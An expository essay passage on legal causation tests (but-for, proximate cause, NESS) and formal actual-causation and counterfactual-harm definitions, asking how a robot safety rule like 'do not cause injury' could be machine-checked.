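# Legal causation tests as a way to settle model-dependent causal verdicts, and what an AI specification can take from them

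## Why a causal verdict depends on a model, and how the law divides the question

In law, causation is the link between a person's conduct and a harm that a court must find before it holds the person responsible for causing the harm. Anglo-American courts have developed tests for this link through accident claims and prosecutions. Philosophers and computer scientists study the same link, which they call "actual causation", and since about 2000 they have written definitions precise enough for a program to apply. Both bodies of work bear on the practical problem of holding a machine to a rule about harm.

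Suppose robots carry crates along warehouse aisles that people also use, and an engineer gives them the rule "do not cause injury to a person". A robot sets a crate down in a walkway under a burnt-out lamp. A worker looking at her handheld scanner trips over the crate and breaks her wrist. Two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the robot violated the rule, because the rule requires a causal verdict, a judgment that one particular event (the robot's setting down the crate) caused another (the fracture). The fracture could also be attributed to the electrician who never replaced the lamp, the worker, or whoever planned the robot's route.

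The rule would be much easier to check without the word "cause". A robot system can keep a trace, which records one run as a sequence of states and actions. A machine-checked specification is a requirement precise enough for a program to decide whether the system's behaviour meets it. "No moving robot comes within half a metre of a person" is one example, at least if the sensors are good, because a program can go through the trace state by state and report a violation at the first state in which the distance is too small. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an auditing system for fleets of robots in factories and warehouses that treats harmful outcomes this way. The operator declares the outcome as a condition on the recorded state, such as the gap between a human and a robot being below a threshold, and the condition is true or false at each moment.

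Finding out whose command caused the outcome takes a separate computation. Du and Chen build a causal model of the incident and then re-run the recorded events with the suspect command changed. They need both steps because the trace records the crate, the dark aisle and the fall, but not what would have happened if the robot had put the crate somewhere else.

### A small causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others, and its use is to work out what would have happened. Three variables are enough for the accident in the aisle:

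- C is 1 if the robot leaves a crate in the walkway, and 0 if it does not.
- D is 1 if the aisle is dark, and 0 if it is lit.
- I is 1 if the worker is injured, and 0 if she is not.

If the worker would have seen the crate in good light, the equation for the injury is I = min(C, D), meaning that she is injured only when the crate is there and the aisle is dark. As with assignment in a programming language, the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. Hitchcock illustrates this in *Pearl on Actual Causation* with a two-line model in which a girl throws a rock and a window breaks if and only if she throws. Logically, each event implies the other, but the causal equation goes only from the throw to the window, because stopping the throw saves the window, while shielding the window does not stop the throw.

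Factors outside the model fix the starting values, and a particular setting of those factors is called the context. On the evening of the accident, the context makes C and D both 1, so I is 1. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we set C to 0, then I = min(0, 1) = 0, and the worker walks through unhurt. Setting D to 0 gives the same result.

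A causal verdict needs a context and a definition of "cause" as well as the model's equations. The equations would be the same on an evening when nobody left a crate anywhere. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) points out that this is true of causal models in general, whose equations do not depend on what actually happened. The simplest definition of "cause" is the courts' but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Computer scientists often prefer a more generous definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an act can be a cause if the harm would have depended on it given some permitted supposition about the other variables.

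### What the modeler chooses

Halpern and Hitchcock treat a model's equations as its objective part. Once someone has picked the variables, there is a fact about which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check them by experiment. For example, someone could leave crates in lit and unlit warehouse aisles and see who stumbles. The choice of variables has no comparable check because no set is uniquely right, so Halpern and Hitchcock regard judgments of actual causation as partly subjective.

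Their illustration is a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer blames the design of the road, and an educator blames poor driver training. A sociologist points to the pub near the highway where the driver got drunk, and a psychologist points to the driver's recent breakup with his girlfriend. All four answers are reasonable, and each follows from some choice of variables. None of the experts need be wrong about how cars, roads or drunk people behave. The same difficulty arises in disputes over AI systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how lay people assign causation when AI plays a part in a harm, separates proving a causal link from the earlier problem of selecting which element of a complicated causal structure counts as the cause.

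The factors a modeler leaves out affect the causal verdict as much as the ones included. If the warehouse manager treats the darkness as a given, D is no longer a variable and the equation becomes I = C. That equation is correct for a dark aisle, but the model now has no variable for the burnt-out lamp, so the lamp can't count as a cause of anything under any definition of "cause".

The modeller must also choose the values of each variable. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a homeowner whose front door is stuck, so that a normal push fails and a solid push opens it. A variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough to explain whether the door opens. If a burglar alarm goes off at any push, the variable needs three values, because the two-valued version doesn't distinguish a normal push from no push. The choice of values also limits the possible baselines. A baseline is the conduct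 that one substitutes for the actual conduct when asking what would have happened otherwise. For a robot that was travelling at two metres per second, the only alternative value might be "standing still", or the values might also include "one metre per second".

The causal verdict also depends on how the harm is described. Jones would not have died if he had never been born, but coroners don't list birth as a cause of death. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by the choice of outcome variable. If the variable distinguishes between Jones dying shortly before his eightieth birthday and Jones living on, both values presuppose that he was born, so his birth is no longer a possible cause.

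McDonald (2022), in *Apt Causal Models and The Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that insisting on accurate models is too simple a way to narrow the options, because a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, and somebody has to choose that space. The robot's crate might illustrate this. "The worker is injured if and only if there is a crate" is accurate as long as the aisle is dark in every possibility under discussion, but inaccurate once the possibilities include a working lamp.

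A causal verdict is therefore model-relative, since it can be true in one acceptable causal model of a situation and false in another. Some models are still better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a lawyer who argues in court that faulty brakes caused an accident. The lawyer has to be able to justify the model behind that claim, and the opponent has to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. A model is defective if two of its variables stand for logically connected events, such as Martha's saying "hello" and Martha's saying "hello" loudly, since no intervention could produce the loud greeting without the greeting. If two people fired at the victim, a model is also inadequate if it has no variable, such as the side on which the bullet entered, that separates the two accounts of the death. These standards rule out bad models, though Halpern and Hitchcock concede that they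 usually leave more than one.

### Verdicts that change as the model grows

Disagreements of this kind need not fade as models become more detailed, even in ordinary engineering. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies the diagrams that safety engineers use to trace a system failure back to combinations of component failures. Its example is a canal lock in Utrecht that an operator opens for migrating fish. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to raise the alert. Suppose the power is out and the public has not raised the alert, but the operator is at work. Is the public's silence a cause of the lock's failure?

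Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the public's silence is a cause if the model has no separate variable for "the alert fails". The definition then allows us to suppose that the power was on and the operator absent, and in that case the outcome depends on the public. Adding that variable means the silence is no longer a cause, even though the two models agree about the lock for every combination of component failures.

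A later, modified version of the definition fixes this problem by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) takes up the same version. Caltais and colleagues prove that, in fault trees, this version's verdicts on component failures depend only on which combinations of failures bring the system down, so equivalent trees give the same verdicts. The engineer still decides which components to include in the tree.

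*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2018) contains the most general result on the subject. Halpern considers only "conservative" additions of variables to a model, which preserve every relation among the old variables. Each old variable must take the same value after the addition as before it, however one sets the other old variables. This rules out changing a verdict by inventing a new causal route. Halpern nevertheless constructs an endless series of models, each a conservative addition to the one before, in which A is not a cause of B in the first model, is a cause in the second, and so on, alternating. The theorem concerns the 2005 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition.

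The construction could be set in a warehouse, where a robot sounds its horn at a corner (A) and a worker comes through unhurt (B). In the first model, neither event affects the other. The second model adds a variable for whether a nearby shelf holds, and the worker is hurt only if the shelf gives way and the horn is silent. The shelf did hold, so nothing that anyone believed about the horn and the worker has changed. But the definition allows us to suppose that it gave way, and the worker's safety then depends on the horn, which makes the horn a cause. Halpern next adds a variable that copies the shelf variable, and adjusts the equation for B so that this supposition no longer meets the definition's conditions, so the horn is no longer a cause. Adding two more variables in the same way, one at a time, changes the verdict twice more.

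Halpern calls the theorem somewhat disconcerting but does not think it is a problem in practice, because the added variables matter only in highly abnormal circumstances. To make this precise, he ranks possible situations by how normal they are and rules out any supposition less normal than what actually happened. If it also counts as abnormal for an added variable to differ from the value its equation gives it in the actual context, the verdict can no longer alternate endlessly. A single event that is not a cause then remains a non-cause, whatever variables are added. For a combination of events, the verdict can go from no to yes and back to no, but never from yes to no and back to yes.

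Halpern acknowledges that the assumption is strong, because it treats the values the new variables actually took as normal. This is plausible for a shelf that held but much less so for a lamp that burnt out, and the variable an accident investigator adds to a model is very often the thing that went wrong. So the guarantee looks weakest in the cases where people are most likely to argue about causes.

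Halpern and Hitchcock had already argued that if the verdict keeps changing as the model grows, an opposing lawyer has a good objection to any single model in the series. They saw a verdict that settles from some point on as a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. Some philosophers look for a theory whose verdicts do not shift in this way. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* sets out one on which a verdict survives the removal of any inessential variable. Such a theory would deal with redundant variables, but it would not tell the engineer what the robot should have done with the crate, and the comparison between the actual evening and the alternative depends on that.

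### How courts split the question

A court must still reach a verdict, and in both tort law (the law of civil claims for injury) and criminal law it conventionally asks two questions in order. The first is whether the conduct contributed to the harm at all (factual cause). The second is whether a factual cause is closely enough related to the harm for liability (proximate cause, which some American lawyers now call scope of liability).

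According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause, while proximate cause has no similarly clear definition. Judges and writers variously require that the cause be direct, that it not be remote, that the harm be foreseeable, or that the route from act to harm not be freakish. They often treat these phrases as synonyms, but the decided cases show that they are not. The encyclopedia's example of a proximate-cause problem is the English case of *Regina v. Blaue*, in which a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds and died. The stabbing was clearly a factual cause, because she would have lived but for it. Whether the attacker legally caused a death that treatment would have prevented is a separate question, and lawyers dispute whether such questions concern fact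 or policy.

Causation is itself only one part of a claim. For negligence, the tort that covers most accidents, the injured person has to establish four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the injured person a certain level of care.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell short of that care in some identifiable respect.
- **Causation:** the conduct was both a factual and a proximate cause of the harm.
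- **Harm:** the injured person suffered damage of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

In the warehouse, the duty might be to keep walkways clear, and the breach would be leaving the crate in one. Du and Chen present their system's findings under the same four headings. One advantage is that a report can state that a robot breached a duty but that the breach made no difference to the outcome, which an auditor that only names a culprit cannot do.

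The engineer's rule, "Do not cause injury to a person", contains causation and harm from that list, but not duty or breach. This puts it closer to strict liability, where a defendant can be liable without having been careless. Whether an injury breaks the rule therefore depends on what counts as a cause. If a distracted worker walks into a robot parked exactly where it should be, the robot is a but-for cause of the bruise. A negligence court would reject a claim about the bruise because there was no breach, and causation would hardly matter. A program that checks only the engineer's rule cannot consider breach, so it has to decide the case on causation.

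To decide factual cause, a court has to make most of the modeling choices described above. It needs a baseline, and breach helps supply one, since the natural comparison is with an evening on which the robot took proper care. But the robot could have taken proper care in several ways, such as putting the crate against the wall or leaving it in the next aisle, which was just as dark and lay on the worker's route. The court must also decide which other circumstances, such as the lamp, to hold fixed, and how to describe the harm. Suppose that a hose lay across the floor ten metres further on, and that without the crate the worker would have tripped over it and sprained an ankle. The harm would then have happened anyway if the court describes it as "an injury at work that evening", but not if the court describes it as the broken wrist.

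Proximate cause requires different decisions. Suppose the ambulance carrying the worker to hospital crashes and she also breaks a leg. Without the crate there would have been no ambulance ride, so the robot's act is a factual cause of the broken leg, and refining the equations won't change that. The court must decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm that makes a crate in a walkway dangerous, whether as tripping or as everything that can follow from a trip. It must also decide whose foresight counts, and as of what moment, and whether the ambulance driver's conduct ends the responsibility of whoever answers for the robot.

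## The but-for test and the baseline it compares with

Under the but-for test, the defendant's conduct is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the test's appeal to the idea that people should be held responsible for the difference they made. If the worker in the dark aisle would have broken her wrist that evening whatever the robot did, it seems unfair to hold whoever is responsible for the robot liable for the injury.

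The test is easy to write down for a causal model. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a version that names the alternative explicitly. Let X be the variable for the conduct, with actual value x and alternative value x′, and let O be the variable for the outcome. Then X = x rather than x′ is a but-for cause of O = o rather than o′ if two conditions hold:

1. In the actual context, X = x and O = o.
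2. In the same context and with the same equations, setting X to x′ gives O = o′, where o′ is different from o.

The crate in the dark aisle meets both conditions, with C = 1 as the conduct and C = 0 as the alternative. A program can check this by re-running the model once for each alternative value of X. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) calls such a check quite feasible, whereas checking its broader definition of cause can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

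The formula can be applied only after someone has chosen what X, x′ and O stand for. X could be driving or driving too fast, x′ could be a slower speed or standing still, and O could be "a collision" or "a fracture of the left shin at 14:03".

### The test in American law today

The US Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died in April 2010 after a binge that included marijuana, stolen oxycodone and heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of twenty years for the dealer when death "results from" the use of the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted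 Burrage.

The Supreme Court reversed. It gave "results from" its ordinary meaning, which it took to be the but-for test, and cited the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American criminal law, for the same view. It illustrated the test with a baseball game. If the first batter hits a home run and his team wins 1–0, the win resulted from the home run, even though it also resulted from good pitching. If the team wins 5–2, nobody would say the win resulted from that home run. Likewise, poison given to a man already weakened by several diseases is a cause of his death if he would have lived without it. The Court left open the case in which the drug would have been enough to kill by itself.

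Even in *Burrage* the comparison needs a baseline. The statute refers to the use of the drug, so the test removes that use, and the experts considered what would have happened if Banka had not taken the heroin. But he had other pills at home, and a man in the middle of a binge who had run out of heroin might well have taken more of them.

Six years later, the Supreme Court decided a case that turned on the baseline, *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate for the county, lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people "because of" their sex. The majority read "because of" as the but-for test and told courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and the other fails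 to signal a turn, each may be a but-for cause of the crash. An employer therefore can't escape liability by pointing to another reason for the dismissal.

The result of changing one thing depends on what we hold fixed. If we change Bostock's sex and keep his attraction to men, the comparison is with a woman who is attracted to men, and the county would not have fired her for that. If we keep his attraction to people of his own sex, the comparison is with a gay woman, and an employer that fires gay men and gay women alike would have fired her too. The majority used the first comparison and reasoned that the employer had fired a man for a trait it would not have questioned in a woman. It rejected the employers' reply that they treated the sexes equally as groups, because the statute protects individuals. *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, opens with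 the resulting split, in which the majority relied on a test it called "simple" and three justices disagreed about what the statute covered.

Legislators can also replace the but-for test. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 so that an employee can win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. Other statutes use stricter wording, such as "solely" or "primarily because of".

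### How breach supplies the baseline

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap in the test with a woman who carelessly destroys the life preserver on a boat. A sailor then falls overboard and drowns. To apply the test, we have to imagine something happening in place of her act. The obvious substitute is that the life preserver hangs intact on its hook, but the words "but for" also allow a scenario in which heavy seas destroyed it, or one in which the woman left it alone because she had already pushed the sailor overboard when nobody was around to throw it to him.

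In a negligence case, the claimant has to name the breach, and the court compares what happened with the same activity carried out without that failing. For a driver who was speeding, the baseline is driving at a lawful speed. Staying at home would also have prevented the accident, but it isn't the baseline because the law didn't require it.

The breach also identifies the part of the conduct that the court removes. Wright (2001) argues in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* that the question must be whether the wrongful aspect of the conduct, such as the excess speed, contributed to the injury. He wants that aspect described exactly. If the carelessness was leaving a loaded gun lying around, for example, "leaving a gun lying around" would be too vague.

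Some prominent American scholars, above all Robert Keeton and Leon Green, disagreed and preferred to ask whether the defendant's conduct as a whole was a cause. Factual cause then becomes almost trivial to establish, and liability depends mainly on the later question of whether the harm matches the risk that made the conduct wrongful. Wright replies that this approach can lead to absurd results and that the courts have clearly rejected it.

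One influential text did adopt this approach. The first Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law published by the American Law Institute, made people who carried on "ultrahazardous" activities strictly liable for harm that resulted from whatever made the activity so dangerous. The second Restatement required only that the harm result from the activity. This changes the baseline from "the activity without its dangerous aspect" to "no activity at all". The engineer's rule, "do not cause injury to a person", is also strict, and its wording gives no more help than the second Restatement's in choosing between those baselines.

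The same method works when the breach is a failure to act. In *Kirincich v. Standard Dredging Co* (1940), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the legal scholar Joseph Beale's formula that a failure to perform a duty is a cause only if performing it would have prevented the result. A standard illustration is an English case about a cart driver who carelessly let go of his horses' reins. A child ran out in front of the horses, too late for anyone to have stopped them. The accident would not have happened without the cart, but it would still have happened if the driver had been holding the reins, so his breach was not a cause.

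### A robot that drives too fast

Suppose a warehouse robot is driving at 8 km/h where the limit is 6 km/h. It takes 0.2 seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 1 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it covers 0.2v metres before it starts to brake and v²/2 metres while braking.

- At 8 km/h (2.22 m/s), the stopping distance is 0.44 + 2.47, or about 2.9 metres.
- At 6 km/h (1.67 m/s), it is 0.33 + 1.39, or about 1.7 metres.

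A person steps into the aisle in front of the robot and stands still. The robot hits her. Did its speeding cause the collision?

| Where she steps out | What happened at 8 km/h | Baseline: drove at 6 km/h | Baseline: did not drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m ahead | Collision at about 6 km/h | Collision at about 2.4 km/h, so not a cause | No collision, so a cause |
| 2 m ahead | Collision at about 4.9 km/h | Robot stops 28 cm short, so a cause | No collision, so a cause |

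With "did not drive" as the baseline, the robot's conduct is a cause in both cases. It would also be a cause if the robot had been driving at 6 km/h and had hit her at 2.4, so this baseline can't distinguish a careful robot from a careless one. With "drove at 6" as the baseline, the verdict depends on where she stepped out. At 2 metres, the robot would have narrowly missed her without the extra speed, but at 1.5 metres it would have hit her anyway, as with the child and the horses.

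The speed limit makes the baseline unusually definite, but a claimant might reject it. Below about 5.5 km/h, the robot would have stopped within 1.5 metres. The person who stepped out at that distance could therefore argue that a busy aisle required walking pace, say 5 km/h, whatever the posted limit. If the court agrees, the breach becomes driving faster than 5 km/h, and the but-for answer at 1.5 metres changes from no to yes, even though the trace of the robot's run is the same.

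The but-for test also requires choosing when the alternative conduct begins. The table leaves the robot where it was when the person stepped out and changes only its speed from then on. Suppose we instead slow it to 6 km/h from the moment it entered the aisle, 10 metres back. In the 4.5 seconds it took to cover those 10 metres, it would have covered only 7.5. In the 1.5-metre case, the person would then have stepped out 4 metres ahead of it, and it would have stopped with more than 2 metres to spare. On this baseline, speeding is a cause even in that case, but only because it brought the robot to that spot at that moment. At 10 km/h, the robot would already have passed her. Courts have faced the same problem in coincidence cases such as *Berry v. Sugar Notch*, in which a speeding train reached a tree just as it fell, and they usually deal with it through the scope of the risk.

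### How finely to describe the harm

In the 1.5-metre case, the speeding was not a but-for cause if the harm is defined as "a collision". But the robot hit the person at about 6 km/h instead of 2.4 km/h, with more than six times the energy. If the faster impact broke her shin and the slower one would only have bruised it, the speeding was a but-for cause of the fracture.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the official commentary to the Model Penal Code favours a detailed description of the harm, so the court asks whether that particular harm would have happened where, when and in the manner it did without the defendant's conduct. This is meant to help when each of two causes would have been enough by itself. If two fires burn down the same house, for example, either fire alone might have burned it a little differently. But with enough detail, almost everything becomes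 a cause. If we describe a bruise down to the last burst blood vessel, then the weight of the robot's load, the wear on its tyres and the thickness of the person's trousers are all but-for causes of that exact bruise.

The description of the harm must account for its timing. Everyone dies eventually, so a killer's act is necessary only for the victim to die as early as he did. Some courts, as in the Delaware case *Oxendine v. State*, therefore require a cause to hasten the harm. An act that only delays the harm does not count, even though the harm would not have occurred at that moment without it. For example, a surgeon who keeps a dying patient alive from Monday to Friday has not caused the death on Friday under this rule.

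This rule suits deaths and fires but is awkward for the robot. When the person steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the speeding robot reaches her after 0.74 seconds, whereas at 6 km/h from the same place it would have taken 1.2 seconds. The speeding hastened the collision by nearly half a second, so on a literal reading it was a cause after all. Speeding would likewise count as a cause of every collision that a lower speed would only have delayed. A judge can dismiss half a second as trivial and still take a month of lost life seriously, but a program would need a threshold, probably a different one for each kind of harm.

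The half-second also exposes an assumption in the example. The person stood still, but with an extra half-second she might have stepped back.

### When nobody knows what would have happened

The answer can remain in doubt even when the baseline and the description of the harm are both clear. The best-known example is the Second Circuit's *New York Cent. R. v. Grimstad* (1920). Angell Grimstad was captain of a barge that was lying at a pier when a tug bumped it. His wife felt the shock, came out of the cabin and found him in the water about 10 feet away, holding up his hands. He could not swim. She ran back for a small line, but he had disappeared by the time she returned.

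A jury found the railroad that owned the barge negligent for not equipping it with life preservers. Life preservers in the strict sense are worn before a person enters the water, so they would not have helped Grimstad. The court therefore read the claim as covering life buoys, which people throw to someone already in the water. It reasoned that for a buoy to have saved him, his wife would have had to fetch it sooner than she fetched the line and throw it within his reach, he would have had to seize it, and it would have had to keep him afloat. The court found no evidence for any of these steps, held that the jury had been guessing, and reversed the judgment.

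A different breach would have raised a different question. The court said a jury might well conclude that a rail along the deck would have kept someone from falling in the dark. It assumed the fall itself happened without negligence, because there was no testimony on that point.

Twenty years later, *Kirincich* reached the opposite result on similar facts. A deckhand fell from a barge before dawn. His crewmates threw him heaving lines an inch thick, one of which landed within two feet of him, but he never took hold of any. The Third Circuit thought he might have saved himself if they had thrown something larger that floated, since a drowning man clutches at whatever he finds. It preferred the approach of Judge Learned Hand, who had written in another drowning case that courts should not insist on certainty where it is impossible. The judges admitted at the start of their opinion that the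 result depended on the outlook of the court deciding the case.

The two courts agreed about the baseline, a vessel with suitable rescue equipment, and about the harm. They disagreed about how much doubt a claimant may leave, which is a question about the burden of proof. Courts can also respond to such doubt by changing the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they sometimes in effect ask only whether the harm would have been less likely without the act. *Burrage* is evidence against this as a general rule, since the Court reversed despite testimony that Banka would have been much less likely to die without the heroin.

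A robot's records remove some of this doubt. Its speed, reaction time and braking are known, so we can calculate where it would have stopped. But how the person would have used another half-second is as uncertain as whether Grimstad's wife would have thrown a buoy straight.

### Definitions of harm with a default

Computer scientists who want machines to avoid harm have written definitions that need the same choice of baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action against a "default action" that the user of the definition has to supply. Write U for how well off the person actually is, and U* for how well off she would have been under the default action. The harm is then the expected value of

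max(0, U* − U),

where the expectation covers whatever the evidence leaves uncertain. This amounts to the but-for test with a size attached. Suppose that being unhurt is worth 1 to the person in the aisle, a bruise 0.8 and a broken shin 0.4. If she steps out 1.5 metres ahead and the robot breaks her shin, the harm is 0.4 when the default is driving at 6 km/h and 0.6 when the default is staying parked.

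In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues use a "default utility" instead. This is a level of well-being, d, below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms a person under two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for her than d.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call it "strict harm" if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have left her worse off. If the default d is 0.8, a robot that keeps to the limit and bruises someone does no harm, because a bruise is no worse than the default. If d is 1, the robot does harm her, provided that "stay parked" is among the alternatives.

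The main example is an autonomous car on a highway that detects a stationary car ahead. The system's design gives a driver ten seconds to take over, but the crash is only eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its occupant, Bob. If it had done nothing, Bob and the other driver would have been hurt much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury.

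Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, and they take 1 as the default. The manufacturer's model has two actions, steering into the fence and doing nothing. On a plain but-for comparison, steering into the fence was better for Bob than doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues still find harm, because their broader definition of cause allows them to hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the other one. The harm is not strict, so the manufacturer can argue that the action was justified. Bob's model adds a third action, alerting him. If he is right about his driving, alerting him would have left him unhurt, so steering into the fence strictly harmed him.

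The two sides agree on the default utility but disagree about which actions were open to the car, so the default utility has not replaced the choice of a baseline. A negligence court would treat the dispute as a question of breach and ask whether a careful manufacturer would have made the car alert a driver who had eight seconds left. If so, the court would face the problem in *Grimstad*, because nobody knows whether Bob would have looked up, understood the danger and swerved in time.

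### Is a disputed default a feature?

Both groups accept that people may disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues call the freedom to choose it "a feature of our definition", and Richens and colleagues call it "a feature rather than a fault".

They have a good argument for letting the default vary, because a single default for every situation would get some cases wrong. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a patient the treatment that clinical guidelines require with a passer-by who has no duty to the patient and also does nothing. The patient dies in both cases. The causal model, the conduct and the outcome can all be identical, yet most people would say that the doctor harmed the patient and the passer-by merely failed to help. The definition can express this difference because the doctor's default is to give the treatment and the passer-by's is to do nothing.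 Defaults can also depend on custom. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% of patients survive under either treatment. If the default is "no treatment", Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those who would have recovered without treatment but are killed by it.

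In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. The 16% are the patients who die after Treatment 1 and would have survived with Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues get this figure by counting the other treatment as an alternative and taking a cured patient as the default. The 20% also depends on their broader definition of cause, since half of those patients would have died without treatment. A regulator that banned any treatment harming more than 15% of patients would allow both treatments under the first calculation and ban both under this one, although the medical facts are undisputed.

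Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is "no treatment", a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Someone who wanted only to minimize harm would then let half the patients die rather than use Treatment 2. The objection is not quite fair to the other group, whose proposed machine weighs harm against the patient's overall prospects. It maximizes expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ sets how much weight harm gets. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the machine withholds Treatment 2 only if λ exceeds 3. But the objection does apply to a bare instruction to do no harm, which is close to what the engineer gave the robots.

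The two groups also test each other's defaults on harder cases. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medication to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did no harm under the definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, not a statement of what is right, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. They offer a counterexample in which Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. If the default utility is what Bob had at the start, the theft did him no harm, because he has not fallen below that level.

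In all these examples, the default comes from somebody's sense of what the case is about. Both groups acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing it. Their claim therefore holds for people who are still arguing, because writing down the default shows them exactly where they disagree, but not for a rule that a program has to apply to a finished run. If the default is blank, the program can't return a verdict, and if someone fills it in after the accident, that person decides the case.

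The but-for test in negligence law also leaves open what the defendant would have done instead, but the duty of care limits the possible answers, and the claimant has to specify a particular breach. Sometimes the duty is as definite as a posted limit of 6 km/h, set before anyone stepped into the aisle. An engineer could likewise write "drive at the limit" into the specification as the default alternative to speeding. The rule "Do not cause injury to a person" has no such default, so the engineer would have to supply one for every kind of act it covers.

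## Several sufficient causes: the NESS test and the substantial-factor test

The but-for test can give an absurd answer even when an engineer has fixed the baseline and described the harm precisely. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have burned the house without it. The court in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927) faced a similar case and held that the railway's fire was still a cause. Wright also discusses *Corey v. Havener* (1902), in which two motorcycles roared past a wagon at the same moment, one on each side, and the horse bolted. Either motorcycle alone might have frightened it.

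Lawyers and philosophers call such a harm overdetermined. Overdetermination is easily confused with preemption, in which one process produces the harm before another can. Suppose one fire burns the house down at noon and a second arrives at one o'clock. The but-for test again identifies no cause, since the second fire would have destroyed the house if the first had not. But hardly anyone would call the second fire a cause, because the house had already burned down when it arrived. A better test has to count both fires as causes when they merge, but only the first when they arrive an hour apart.

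### Necessary for a sufficient set

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the basis of such a test in 1959, and Wright developed it from the 1980s on under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it was part of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The idea descends from David Hume, who held that judgments about particular causes rest on general laws, and from John Stuart Mill, who added that several sets of conditions may each be sufficient for the same result, even on a single occasion.

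In the case of the merged fires, one set of conditions contains one fire, the oxygen, the dry timber and the lack of rain, but not the other fire. That set is enough to burn the house down, but would not be enough without the fire it contains, so that fire is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire. The word "necessary" excludes irrelevant facts. If the person who lit the fire had a pink ribbon in her hair, we could add the ribbon to the set, but the set would still be sufficient without it.

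Hart and Honoré seem to have assumed that a cause must be either necessary for the harm or sufficient for it independently of the competing cause. Wright argues that it need be neither. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), twenty-six mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the land downstream useless. No single discharge was sufficient to cause harm, and presumably none was necessary, because the others would have caused the harm without it. But if it took twenty discharges to cause the harm, each was a necessary part of a sufficient set made up of itself and nineteen others. The court held all the owners responsible, and Wright thinks any other result would have been absurd.

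The one o'clock fire fails the test because Wright's "sufficient" requires every condition in the relevant causal law to have actually been present, and one of those conditions is that the house was still standing when the fire reached it. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, distinguish this causal sufficiency from merely lawful sufficiency, which requires only that the facts and the laws of nature together entail the result. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the height. Causal laws, as Wright uses the term, run only from cause to effect.

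### A version for causal models

Wright states the test in words. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates it into causal models by treating each equation as a summary of the causal laws for one variable. The translation has three steps:

1. A set of events is sufficient for an outcome if, in the actual context, the outcome's own equation yields that outcome whatever values the variables outside the set take.
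2. An event is a direct NESS cause of the outcome if it happened, and if some set of other actual events is sufficient for the outcome with it but not without it.
3. An event is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the outcome.

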